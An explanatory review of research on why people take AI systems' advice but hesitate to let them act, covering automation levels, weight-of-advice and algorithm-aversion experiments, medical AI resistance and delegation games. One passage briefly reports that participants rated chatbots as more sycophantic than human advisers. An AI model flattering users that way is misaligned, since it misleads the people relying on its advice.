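# Why users accept AI advice but withhold authority to act

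## Advice and authority: what the difference is and how it is measured

A person who needs a flight can use an AI system in three ways. The system can suggest a flight, which the traveller then books on the airline's site. It can fill in the whole booking, including the seat and card number, and wait for the traveller to confirm. Or it can search, choose and pay, then send the traveller the ticket. The same model may search and choose equally well in all three cases, but only in the third can it buy the ticket without the traveller first approving the purchase.

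A traveller who asks an AI for a suggestion and uses it to make their own decision is taking advice. If they let the system pay, they have delegated the decision and given the system authority to act, which means permission to carry out a choice without a person approving it first. A booking that the system prepares for approval still counts as advice, even though software does nearly all the work, because nothing happens until the traveller approves it. Developers use the term "AI agent" for an AI system that has tools to run code, send messages or make payments, and "permission prompt" for its request for approval.

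People treat advising and acting as different roles for AI. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, showed 121 people in the US and UK three AI advisers and asked which, if any, they would use for tasks such as handling an apology or screening job candidates. Participants turned down all three in 12% of cases when they would consult the adviser, 27% when it would draft a message for review, and 38% when it would act for them. The consulting and acting figures come from the same six tasks, so differences between tasks can't explain the 26-point gap. The drafting figure comes from other tasks and is harder to compare. The choices were hypothetical and don't show why people refused. There are at least five plausible reasons.

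### Where authority begins

Engineers needed a vocabulary for this long before chatbots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, an MIT report on steering underwater vehicles from a distance. According to Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the levels were meant to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or it isn't, and were never intended as guidance for designers.

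The wording that most people now cite comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. It differs a little from the original: at the bottom of the 1978 scale, as *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) describes it, the human does everything up to the point where the computer takes over to execute the decision. In the 2000 version the computer offers no help at all at level 1. In paraphrase, with the flight added:

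| Level | What the computer does | Booking a flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts | The traveller searches and books alone |
| 2 | Sets out all the options | Lists every flight that day |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | Shows three |
| 4 | Suggests one | Recommends the 9:40 |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Fills in the booking and waits for a yes |
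| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Announces that it will book in ten minutes |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Books and sends the ticket |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only if asked | Books; the traveller has to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if it chooses to | Books, and may or may not mention it |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | Books whatever the traveller wants |

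Authority to act begins at level 6, where the system buys the ticket unless the traveller stops it. At level 5, it buys the ticket only if the traveller approves. A traveller who is watching the screen can prevent the purchase just as easily at either level, but one who has fallen asleep will end up with a ticket only at level 6.

Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, a paper for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, calls the advice side "Approval" and the authority side "Override". Under Approval, a subordinate, human or machine, submits a plan and cannot proceed until the supervisor accepts it. Under Override, the subordinate proceeds unless the supervisor steps in, and Miller warns that the supervisor may not be able to do so quickly enough.

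Parasuraman and colleagues added a second dimension by splitting a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out) and observing that designers can automate each stage to a different degree. A typical travel assistant gathers and ranks fares without human help, recommends one, and leaves payment to the user.

The stages matter here because selecting an action and carrying it out can be automated separately. A traveller who picks a flight and tells the software to pay for it has automated the last stage without giving up any choice. If the traveller instead accepts an assistant's single recommendation every time, the assistant has in effect taken over the selecting, but it still has no authority. An assistant has authority, in the sense that matters here, only if it performs both stages with no approval in between.

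Authority also varies in degree. Miller points out that the instruction "Get me to LAX on Monday" leaves a subordinate far more to decide than one that specifies the booking site, a non-stop flight and a rental car. Likewise, a subordinate who can commit $5,000 has more autonomy than one who must ask about anything over $100. So one person can give an agent full authority over groceries and none over flights, and any figure for how many people "let AI buy things" depends heavily on which things the researcher meant.

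*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) argues that the ladder's single scale wrongly implies that every gain in automation reduces human control. It proposes separate axes for automation and human control, so that a device can score high on both. Shneiderman says that people who use elevators and cameras appreciate the automation and still think of themselves as operating the device. An agent that books without asking, but only refundable fares under a price ceiling, leaves the traveller more control than an agent with neither limit, though both are at level 7.

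This criticism seems right about design, and it suggests that some people refuse to let an agent act because the option they were offered was badly designed. It is a weaker objection to using the levels for measurement, since we can still tell whether a person had to approve the purchase.

### Two measures that can disagree

Psychologists usually study advice-taking by asking for a number twice. A participant makes an estimate, sees someone else's, and then gives a final one. The weight of advice is the share of the distance that the participant moved:

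weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a traveller guesses that a fair price for a short flight is $100, an AI system estimates $140, and the traveller settles on $120, the weight of advice is (120 − 100) / (140 − 100) = 0.5. The weight would be 0 if the traveller stayed at $100 and 1 if they moved to $140.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. Participants moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral, and 48% when it suggested high quality. When two estimates are independent and about equally accurate, averaging them is the sensible response, so people generally take less advice than they should. They also do this with advice from other people, so an experiment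 needs a human adviser for comparison before a low weight on AI advice can be attributed to the AI.

The measure is undefined when the advice matches the first estimate, because the denominator is then zero. Its average can also mislead. If half the participants ignore the advice and half adopt it outright, the mean is 0.5 although nobody compromised. Soll and Larrick raised this problem about the whole literature, according to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*. The measure also covers only people who received advice, so how often people consult an AI has to be measured separately from how much they then defer to it. In a forecasting game with 69 participants, described in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), participants sometimes had to take an extra step to reach a personal AI assistant. Some never tried, and others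 tried and failed.

Researchers mostly measure delegation as a yes-or-no choice, in which a person either hands over the decision or keeps it. The same person can therefore look open-minded when measured on advice and stubborn when measured on delegation. Suppose a traveller thinks the AI's judgement is as good as their own. Given advice, the traveller averages the two judgements and scores 0.5. Asked to choose between deciding and letting the AI decide, the traveller would otherwise be indifferent, so even a slight preference for being in charge leads them to keep the decision every time.

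Users also sometimes let an AI system act for them while giving its advice little weight. Someone who flies every week may barely revise their own estimate of a fair price after seeing the AI's, yet still let an agent book their work trips because they value an hour saved more than a slightly better fare.

Experimental evidence indicates that the choice of measure can change a study's conclusion. In earlier studies, feedback on how forecasts turned out pushed people away from algorithms when they predicted an outcome from a set of cues, but toward algorithms when they extended a time series. Harvey and De Baets (2025), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, noticed that the cue studies had asked people to choose between forecasts, while the time-series studies had measured advice-taking. When they ran a time-series study that used a choice instead,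 the conflict between the findings disappeared.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) report in *Algorithm Appreciation* that people's preference for algorithmic advice weakened when the alternative was their own estimate rather than another adviser's.

### When handing over pays

The following rule is an illustration that no one has fitted to data, but it helps separate the possible reasons for refusal. Let c be the burden on the user of checking an agent's choice, which is mostly time. The agent makes an error with probability e, the user's check catches an error with probability d, and an uncaught error causes a loss of L. The user places a value k on keeping control and avoiding blame.

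A user who checks pays c and still loses e × (1 − d) × L on average, from errors that the check misses. A user who hands over saves c, loses e × L on average, and gives up k. Comparing the two, handing over is better when

c > e × d × L + k

Suppose checking a booking costs $1 of time, a check catches half of all errors, an error costs $100, and k is 50 cents. With an error rate of 2%, the right-hand side is 0.02 × 0.5 × 100 + 0.50 = $1.50, which is more than $1, so the user keeps checking. At 0.5%, it falls to $0.75 and the user hands over authority. The user switches at an error rate of 1%.

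The result is also sensitive to small changes in the other terms. With L at $1,000, the agent's error rate must fall to one in a thousand before the user stops requiring approval. If k is more than $1, the user always requires approval, even if the agent is perfect. The value of checking also depends on d, and for a user who approves bookings without reading them, both c and d are close to zero. Such a user may keep clicking "approve" indefinitely, because the click takes almost no effort and still feels like control.

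The rival explanations for why people withhold authority enter the rule in different places, so different experiments can pick them out:

- Weak performance is a matter of e, and of L where mistakes are hard to undo. If this is most of the story, people will hand over as agents improve. They act on the error rate they believe in, though, and somebody who last tried an agent two years ago may believe in a bad one, so a delay is compatible with this explanation.
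- Love of control is part of k. The clean test is to make the agent at least as good as the person and see whether the person gives up money to decide anyway. Economists call that amount the control premium. Better agents do nothing to reduce it.
- Liability enters twice. L is only the part of the loss that falls on the user, so a guarantee that refunds wrong bookings shrinks it. Blame belongs in k: an assistant whose software sends the boss to the wrong city has to explain why nobody looked. To separate blame from love of control, an experimenter can change who answers for the error and leave everything else alone.
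- Habit and defaults don't appear in the rule, because a user who leaves the settings as they came never makes the comparison. The test is to flip the default. If behaviour follows, when none of the costs have changed, the earlier behaviour was weak evidence of what users wanted.
- Outside rules take the option away. If a bank, an employer or a regulator requires a person to approve each payment, the user's own values for these terms make no difference, and only a change in the rule will show what they were.

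These reasons are hard to separate cleanly in practice. A company that worries about being sued may ship its agent with approval switched on, and an outside observer may then mistake that legal precaution for habit. Only some of the cases allow a decent guess at how much each reason contributes.

### What people say and what they do

Much of the evidence on AI and authority comes from surveys. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which are what people say they would choose, from revealed preferences, which are inferred from their behaviour.

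*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap between advice and delegation in people's stated preferences than in their actual use. In the experiment, 243 people played a trading game in groups of three. An AI Advisor was available in one game, a Coach that commented on the player's own plan in another, and a Delegate that acted without any chance of a veto in a third. When asked afterwards which they would want in future, 44% chose the Advisor and 19% the Delegate, a gap of 25 points. But when each was available, 72% had used the Advisor for at least one proposal and 65% had used the Delegate, a gap of 7 points.

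That comparison somewhat overstates the Delegate's appeal. It counts people who used the Delegate even once, and players in a Delegate game could choose only between the Delegate and doing the work themselves, whereas the survey let them pick any of the modes or none. Still, many people who would not name the Delegate as their favourite were willing to let it act for them when only a small bonus was at stake.

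Attitudes don't reliably predict advice-taking either. *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2023) found that people forecasting world events said they preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics, but these preferences did not affect how much either kind of advice changed their forecasts. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a donation with a chatbot, another person, or nobody. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic. Donations were the same in all three conditions.

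Usage logs do not settle the matter. Someone answering a survey about AI agents may be picturing a ruined holiday (a large L), while the logs mostly record small purchases that nobody would mind getting wrong. Logs also leave out everyone who never signed up, and they record behaviour under the defaults and rules the product had at the time.

The measured rate of delegation also depends on whether a study counts people or decisions. In a group of 100 travellers, 10 might fly every week and let an agent book, while the other 90 fly twice a year and book for themselves. A survey would correctly find that 10% of travellers delegate, but the booking log would show that the agent made 520 of the year's 700 bookings, or about 74%.

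## Experiments on algorithm aversion: taking advice and giving up the decision

Forecasting experiments avoid most of these counting problems because every participant faces the same decision and the researcher knows whose forecast was better. This comparison matters because it is sensible to refuse a machine that performs worse than you do. Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" only when people choose human judgement over an algorithm that performs better.

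The algorithm in most of these experiments is a statistical formula, not a chatbot or an agent. The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies in 1954 and found that such formulas predicted outcomes like grades and parole violations better than human judges did. In a later meta-analysis of 136 studies, their average advantage was 10%. Experts who heard about Meehl's results were sceptical, and according to Logg and colleagues, the belief that people distrust algorithms rested for decades on such anecdotes. When researchers tested this belief, they got conflicting results.

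### Betting on a model after seeing it err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which people bet on either a human forecaster or a statistical model. People used the model less once they got to know it. Dietvorst later told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, that the team had expected them to use it more.

In three of the experiments, participants acted as university admissions officers. They read the applications of real MBA students and predicted each student's later success as a percentile among classmates. In the other two, people recruited online ranked US states from 1 to 50 by number of departing airline passengers. The researchers had built a model for each task from the same kinds of information participants received, and told them so.

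Four of the experiments varied what people saw before choosing whose forecasts would determine their bonus. Some saw no forecasts. Others made practice forecasts, saw the model's, or saw both sets side by side, and in each case learned the right answers. In the admissions task, the choice covered ten forecasts, each worth $1 if it came within 5 percentiles of the truth. In the airline task, it covered a single forecast, worth $1 if perfect and 15 cents less for each rank of error. People who chose the model could not overrule it afterwards, so the choice measured delegation, although little money depended on it.

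The largest experiment used the airline task and had 1,036 participants. *Reproducing the original findings*, an online teaching page that reanalyses the raw data, gives the counts for each group:

| What participants had seen | Tied their bonus to the model |
|---|---|
| No forecasts | 54% (145 of 267) |
| Their own forecasts | 60% (157 of 261) |
| The model's forecasts | 44% (111 of 253) |
| Both | 42% (106 of 255) |

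With the groups pooled, 57% of participants who had not seen the model perform bet on it, compared with 43% of those who had. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly affect participants' choices.

In this experiment the model's forecasts were off by about 4 ranks on average and the participants' by about 8, so a bet on the model earned 49 cents on average and a bet on oneself 30 cents. The gap was smaller in the admissions task, where the model missed by 23 percentiles and people by 27 in the first experiment. Across all five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both sets of practice forecasts saw the model do better. Among those people, Dietvorst and colleagues still found significantly less willingness to bet on the model in three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison.

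Part of this drop was a reasonable correction rather than a bias. Participants in the airline task who had not seen the model perform expected it to rank 30 of the 50 states perfectly, but it managed only 6. Those who had seen it perform expected about 15, which was still far too many.

But beliefs about accuracy, including the model's error rate e, don't fully explain people's choices. Participants who had seen both sets of forecasts thought the model would get about 16 states exactly right and they would get about 9, yet 58% of them bet on themselves. Across the experiments, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, particularly if they had watched the model perform. Either these people placed some value k on not using the model, or they never made the comparison that the rule for handing over describes.

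Later work by Dietvorst supports the second possibility. In one study, described by Chicago Booth, the business school where Dietvorst works, people who learned that an algorithm usually missed their performance goal stuck with human forecasts even when they believed the algorithm would do better. They seem to have judged the algorithm against their goal, when the useful comparison was with the human forecasts. Anyone who reasons this way will hold a visible error against a machine no matter how many errors a person would make in its place.

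Participants also thought that human forecasters were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. People who believe this see a person's error as temporary and a model's error as permanent. The belief is roughly accurate about a fixed formula, though people overestimate how much they themselves will improve. It is less accurate about AI products whose developers replace the underlying model every few months.

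A desire for control cannot be the main explanation for the effect of seeing errors. In the last experiment, participants chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, so they gave up the decision either way, yet seeing the model err still made them less likely to choose it. They chose the model more often than participants in a separate experiment who were choosing between it and their own forecasts. Because this comparison is across experiments, it only suggests that people are more reluctant to use a model when it would replace their own forecasts.

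These results all come from 10 or 15 rounds of feedback in a short session, so they provide little evidence about how people learn over months of use. In the interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Massey wondered what would happen to somebody who used a driving app for three or four months, and mentioned a spouse who was becoming less resistant to such an app each time it succeeded.

### How little control people needed

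*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people were more willing to use an algorithm if they could change its forecasts a little. Allowing this is much easier than making sure they never see the algorithm fail.

The new task was to predict high school students' percentiles on a standardised maths test. The researchers told everyone in advance that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. In a laboratory experiment with 288 people, 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. The share was 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

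An online experiment with 816 people then varied the size of the permitted adjustment:

| Largest change allowed to each forecast | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

The last three figures do not differ significantly. Participants valued being able to move a forecast by 2 percentiles nearly as much as being able to move it by 10, even though a change of 2 can barely reduce a typical error of 17.5.

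Money can't explain this, because the bonus started at 50 cents and fell by only 10 cents for each additional 5 percentiles of average error. Someone who moved every forecast the full 2 percentiles in the right direction would have expected to gain about 4 cents. Participants also changed forecasts by less than they were allowed to. Those who could change them by up to 2 percentiles changed them by 1.3 on average, and those who could change them by up to 10 changed them by 5.

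Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the outcome and did not much care how much. That would make k mostly a fixed penalty for having no say, which disappears as soon as a person has any. Part of the effect has a simpler possible explanation. If you trust yourself not to make a forecast worse, one you may adjust is at least as good as one you may not, so anyone who was nearly indifferent should switch to the model for even a trivial benefit. With 47% choosing the unadjustable model, quite a few people may have been close to indifferent. The jump from 32% to 76% in the laboratory is harder to explain this way. The researchers did not test adjustments smaller than 2 percentiles, so nobody knows whether a purely symbolic one would have worked.

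People want a say over advice from other people as well as from algorithms. In a further experiment with about 2,000 people, some participants could use an algorithm's forecasts and others could use those of an earlier participant. Letting them adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share choosing the algorithm's from 46% to 69%, and the share choosing the other person's from 21% to 41%. Whether or not they could make adjustments, more participants accepted the algorithm's forecasts than the person's.

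Participants in the adjustable groups still entered each forecast themselves, and no forecast counted until they had done so, so the 68% does not show willingness to grant authority. With a 2-percentile limit, the model had practically made the decision, but the person still had to enter it. The experiment shows that people will rely very heavily on a machine as long as nothing goes through without them, which is roughly how a permission prompt works.

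A third experiment bears on whether letting people adjust the model makes them more willing to use it unadjusted later. The researchers assigned each of 818 people a way of using the model for ten forecasts, told them how they had done, and let them choose a method for ten more. Of the people who could adjust the model in the first round, 30% chose to use it without adjustment in the second, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to accept its forecasts unaltered. A period of partial control may therefore make people more willing to give up the rest. But the forced group made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they never found out how bad they were at the task, which could explain some of the difference.

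Limited adjustment did little harm to accuracy. In the second round, people who adjusted the model's forecasts by at most 10 percentiles missed by 17.9 percentiles on average, about the same as the 18.2 for those who left the forecasts alone. Those who changed them freely missed by 20.3, and those who ignored them missed by 24.5. People chose their own method, so better forecasters may have preferred some methods, but this ordering is to be expected when the model is more accurate than the person correcting it.

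### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg and colleagues objected that many studies compare an algorithm only with the participant's own judgement. Because people discount human advice too, the team compared advice from an algorithm with the same advice from a person.

In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, received advice, and guessed again. Everyone saw the same advice, 163 pounds, which was the average of 415 earlier guesses and one pound below the true weight. Half the participants read that it was the average estimate of people in a past experiment, and the other half that an algorithm had calculated it from such estimates. Both descriptions were accurate, since averaging is a simple algorithm. The researchers then repeated the design with forecasts of songs' positions in the US charts and predictions of how attractive, funny and enjoyable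 one person would find another on a date.

| Task | Participants | Weight of advice, "algorithm" | Weight of advice, "people" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's weight | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Chart positions | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Romantic attraction | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

People gave the advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm, an effect called algorithm appreciation. The team asked 119 academic researchers, mostly reached through the mailing list of a society for decision research, to predict the result of the dating experiment. On average, the researchers expected people to give human advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's, but people gave it about 0.11 less.

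The preference is only relative. All the weights in the table are below 0.5, so participants gave their own estimate more weight than the advice, whichever label they saw. In a separate experiment with 671 people, some participants learned that the algorithm's advice drew on the estimates of 314 people, while others received the estimate of one person picked at random. The first group gave the advice a weight of 0.34, and the second gave it 0.24. A participant's own guess adds almost nothing to the average of 314 others, so anyone who cared only about accuracy should have moved nearly all the way to the algorithm's figure.

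Professionals gave advice even less weight. When 70 people who worked in US national security and 301 members of the public made geopolitical and business forecasts, the professionals heavily discounted advice from both people and algorithms. Their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice came from an algorithm. If this holds more widely, the people whom institutions ask to supervise machines may be among the least inclined to use algorithmic advice.

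### Does the measure explain the disagreement?

Logg's participants mostly took advice, whereas Dietvorst's had to give up the decision. People may like taking advice from an algorithm but dislike giving up the decision to it, which would reconcile these findings. This explanation looks plausible because, in the time-series experiment by Harvey and De Baets, a conflict between earlier findings disappeared once the researchers measured choice in both settings.

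Having to give up the decision is not enough by itself to make most people refuse an algorithm. Logg and colleagues tested this with the airline task from the 2015 experiments, asking 403 people to make an all-or-nothing choice before they had seen any forecasts. When the alternative was another participant, 88% tied their pay to the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was themselves. In Dietvorst's own control group, 54% chose the algorithm. Most people will let a model make this kind of forecast for them if they have never seen it fail.

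The two research teams' experiments differed in at least two respects, the measure and whether people saw errors. Neither team measured advice-taking among people who had seen errors. Prahl and Van Swol (2017) did, by giving participants some bad advice along the way. People did not favour human advice in general, but after a bad forecast they cut their use of a computer's advice more than their use of a person's. In contrast, Dijkstra (1999) found that participants judging logic problems kept siding with an "expert system" over a human even after seeing it make mistakes.

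| | Before seeing the algorithm err | After seeing it err |
|---|---|---|
| Taking advice | More weight on the algorithm than on people (Logg and colleagues) | Mixed: a sharper drop for the computer (Prahl and Van Swol), or a lasting preference for it (Dijkstra) |
| Giving up one's own decision | 54% to 66% choose the algorithm | 42% to 44% choose it |

Errors therefore matter under both measures, at least sometimes, so their effect can't be just a by-product of how researchers ask the question. But a weaker version of the reconciliation still holds, in which wanting the final say looks at least as important as disappointment with the model's performance. In the 2016 follow-up, everyone received the same information about the model's errors, and giving people a small say in the result still raised the model's use by more than 20 percentage points. The difference between people who had seen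 the model perform and people who hadn't was somewhat smaller, at 14 or 15 points. The samples and tasks differ, so the exact ranking doesn't deserve much weight.

The comparison with oneself also matters about as much. The drop from 88% to 66% in Logg's experiment occurred because participants were more confident in themselves than in a stranger, while their confidence in the algorithm was the same in both conditions. The 66% is therefore limited evidence about control, because a person who keeps their own forecast may want to be in charge or may believe they are good at forecasting.

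Task type is the remaining difference, and the hardest to isolate. Logg's experiment suggests that people will take an algorithm's advice even about dating, but participants were predicting somebody else's tastes. Earlier studies found that people relied on their friends more than on recommender systems when the question was their own taste in books, films and jokes. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, in a 2026 summary of this literature, adds that reactions depend on whether a task seems objective or subjective, and on whether the algorithm's decision is favourable to the person it concerns. Many of these comparisons change the human as well as the task. The human alternative is usually a doctor in a medical study, but another anonymous participant with no particular skill in a forecasting study, so a preference for the doctor may only reflect respect for doctors.

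### Machines that decide about patients and defendants

Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, ran nine studies on decisions in driving, law, medicine and the military, such as whether to grant parole or carry out a drone strike. Participants preferred a human to make these decisions, partly because they thought a machine can neither fully think nor feel. They still objected when the machine's decision turned out well. Restricting the machine to advising a human on the same decisions made it more acceptable, as did presenting it as more expert, but the aversion was hard to remove altogether.

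These participants were judging who ought to be allowed to decide about other people. They had no decision of their own to hand over, no time to save by doing so and no loss to suffer if it went wrong, so the rule for handing over decisions doesn't apply to them. A lower error rate won't necessarily change these judgements, which probably shape laws and professional rules more than they shape how people use a shopping assistant.

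In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) studied the choices people make as patients. In one experiment they offered students a free stress assessment. About 40% signed up when a doctor would do it and about a quarter when a computer would, although the students read that both were equally accurate. In other experiments people were willing to pay less for automated care and were less sensitive to differences in performance between providers when one of them was a machine.

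Longoni and colleagues propose that people resist medical AI because of "uniqueness neglect", a worry that a machine will treat them as an average case and miss whatever is unusual about them. Several results fit this explanation. People who thought of themselves as more unique resisted more. Resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as tailored to the individual, when the patient was somebody else, and when the AI supported a doctor's decision instead of replacing the doctor.

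The last result reflects patients' wish for a human check on the AI more than a desire for control. Patients have no more control when a doctor takes the AI's advice than when the AI decides alone, but the doctor checks the AI's work and might notice an exception. In the terms used earlier, patients believe that e is higher for them than for the average patient, and they value a check that would catch the error. This is a belief about performance, but figures on average accuracy don't correct it, because a patient can accept that a system is right 85% of the time and still expect to be in the other 15%.

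Both sets of studies find more acceptance of the machine when it only advises, and in both it advises a professional. They offer little evidence about a traveller who lets software book a flight, because no expert stands between the software and the person who bears the consequences.

### How large the effects are in newer work

Average results in this literature depend heavily on which comparisons are included. In *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) combined 442 comparisons of humans and AI from 163 studies with about 82,000 participants. They sorted the comparisons by whether people thought AI was more capable than humans at the task and whether they thought the task called for attention to the individual. People preferred the AI by 0.27 standard deviations when it seemed more capable and personal attention seemed unnecessary. In all other cases, they preferred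 the human by 0.50 standard deviations.

If one group had rated the AI and another the human, the first figure would mean that a randomly chosen rating of the AI was higher than a randomly chosen rating of the human about 58% of the time. The second would mean that the human's rating was higher about 64% of the time. Both effects are moderate, with much overlap between people who prefer the machine and people who don't. For comparison, the gap between the two labels in Logg's weight-guessing experiment was 0.42 standard deviations.

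Qin and colleagues' two conditions can explain much of the conflict. Ranking airlines and estimating weights from photographs meet both, while medical care usually fails the second. But neither condition concerns who has the final say, so these averages can't show how much of the resistance comes from handing over the decision.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) reports a modified version of the 2016 experiment, run with 280 people, in which letting participants change a model's predictions again reduced aversion. Showing some participants how the model had arrived at its predictions made no significant difference, though the sample was too small to rule out a small effect. The result should still discourage developers who hope that better explanations will persuade users to hand over decisions.

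Evidence is weaker for the explanation that people simply dislike machine-made answers. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) reports a preregistered online experiment in which people evaluated answers to objective and subjective economic questions, with varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. Participants did not systematically favour the human answers. Evaluating an answer does not commit anyone to acting on it, so the experiment concerns taking advice rather than giving up the decision, and Logg's results suggest little aversion to taking advice.

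Language models have also been participants in this research. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) reports that eight models, when asked directly, all gave human experts higher trust ratings than algorithms, by 5 to 31 points on average. Changing the label from "algorithm" to "expert algorithm" raised their trust, and changing it to "LLM agent" lowered it. When the models saw both track records and had to bet on one, they tended to pick the algorithm, even where it had performed worse. Researchers who substitute language models for human participants could therefore find aversion or appreciation depending on whether they ask for a rating or a bet. In the betting task, they would also miss the human tendency to abandon a better forecaster after seeing it err.

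## What people pay to keep a decision: experiments on delegation

People hold on to decisions even when another person would do the job well, so some of the reluctance to let an AI system decide has nothing to do with AI. Economists have measured how much money people give up by keeping these decisions. Their experiments give a rough idea of the size of k, the term in the hand-over rule for the value of keeping control and avoiding blame.

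### A card game about authority

In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) paired participants, mostly students in Zurich, for a computer game. One player, the "principal", started with the right to decide, and the other, the "agent", could only make a recommendation. Each pair had to pick one of 36 cards. One card lay face up and paid each player 10 points. Of the 35 face-down cards, one was the principal's favourite, one was the agent's, and 33 paid nothing. A favourite paid its owner 40 points and the other player either 35 or 20, depending on the version of the game.

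At the start of each round, the principal either kept the right to decide or handed it irrevocably to the agent. Both players then chose privately how hard to search. A search level of 45, for example, gave a player a 45% chance of learning what every card was, and cost 25 × 0.45², or about 5 points. Finally, the player without the right to decide recommended a card, and the other player chose one.

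If the principal hands over the decision, an informed agent will pick the agent's own favourite. But an agent in charge also has more reason to search, so the principal can search less and save points. If the agent's favourite pays the principal 35 points, these savings outweigh the loss from not getting the principal's own favourite. In the version where both players get 35 from the other's favourite, a principal who keeps the decision should search at a level of 45, while the agent searches at 35, and the principal can expect 23.3 points. If the principal hands over the decision, the two search levels swap and the principal can expect 24.0. If the agent's favourite pays the principal only 20, keeping the decision is better.

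| Other player's favourite pays the principal / the agent | Predicted delegation | Actual delegation | Principal's average points, kept | Principal's average points, delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 / 35 | 0% | 16.3% | 18.3 | 17.6 |
| 20 / 20 | 0% | 13.9% | 19.0 | 15.0 |
| 35 / 35 | 100% | 35.5% | 19.1 | 24.9 |
| 35 / 20 | 100% | 42.7% | 18.4 | 26.6 |

In the last two versions, principals should always have delegated but did so about 40% of the time. Those who delegated earned 30% more in one version and 45% more in the other.

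In theory, the gain from delegating should have been much smaller, at 3% and 10%, so a mild preference for control would have been enough to make people keep the decision. The actual gain was larger mainly because of how people behaved once the principal had kept control. Principals in charge searched harder than was worthwhile, and many agents without authority stopped searching altogether, although the first 5 percentage points of search cost only 0.06 points. In the last version, agents also earned less when the principal kept control.

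Pessimism about the agents doesn't explain principals' reluctance to delegate. Fehr and colleagues asked principals how hard they expected the agent to search, then calculated what delegating would have earned them if they were right. Delegating would have earned them more than keeping the decision in 68% of cases in the 35/35 version and 92% in the 35/20 version. Even assuming that principals did no searching themselves after delegating, the figures were 47% and 75%.

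A better explanation is that people hate to be overruled. Some principals delegated, searched anyway and found both favourites, then watched the agent pick the agent's own. They earned exactly as much as principals who found nothing and let the agent choose, yet they were much less willing to delegate in the next round. They were about as reluctant as principals whose pair had learned nothing and settled for the 10-point card. When Fehr and colleagues changed the game so that a principal who had delegated could not search, and so could not be overruled, 67% delegated, compared with 41% in a similar game where overruling was possible, even though delegating offered a larger gain in that game.

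Fehr and colleagues think the underlying motive is regret, because an overruled principal knows which card they would have chosen. Principals who turned down more small gambles in a separate task also delegated less, which supports this explanation, though a dislike of losses could produce the same pattern. If regret is the motive, a traveller who has already found a good flight may resent an assistant that books a different one. Users would hand over decisions more easily in tasks where they don't also do the search, because they would have no choice of their own to regret losing.

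### Putting a price on the right itself

The card game can't measure exactly how much people value the right to decide, because a principal's choice also depends on their attitude to risk, their concern for the agent and their guess about what the agent will do. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) presents a method for removing these influences from the measurement.

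The experiment has two parts. In the first, a principal and an agent have a project that either succeeds or fails. Whoever holds the decision right picks one of two versions of the project and an effort level, which is the percentage chance of success. That player alone pays for the effort. The principal names the lowest effort from the agent at which they would be willing to delegate the right. If the agent has privately chosen at least that much effort, the agent gets the right. Otherwise, the principal keeps it.

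The principal does best to name the effort at which they would be indifferent between keeping the decision and delegating it. If they name a higher number, they will sometimes keep the decision when they would rather have delegated it, and if they name a lower one, they will sometimes delegate it when they would rather have kept it. The best number doesn't depend on what they expect from the agent, because it only sets the condition for delegating.

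Each principal's answers define two gambles, the one they face if they keep the right and the one they face if they delegate to an agent who only just meets the minimum. In the second part of the experiment, the same people see these gambles again, in random order, with no mention of principals, agents or the earlier game. They state each gamble's certainty equivalent, the smallest sure payment they would accept in its place. A computer then draws a random offer. If the offer is at least as high as the stated amount, the participant receives the offer. Otherwise, they play the gamble. This procedure gives participants no incentive to overstate or understate the amount they would accept.

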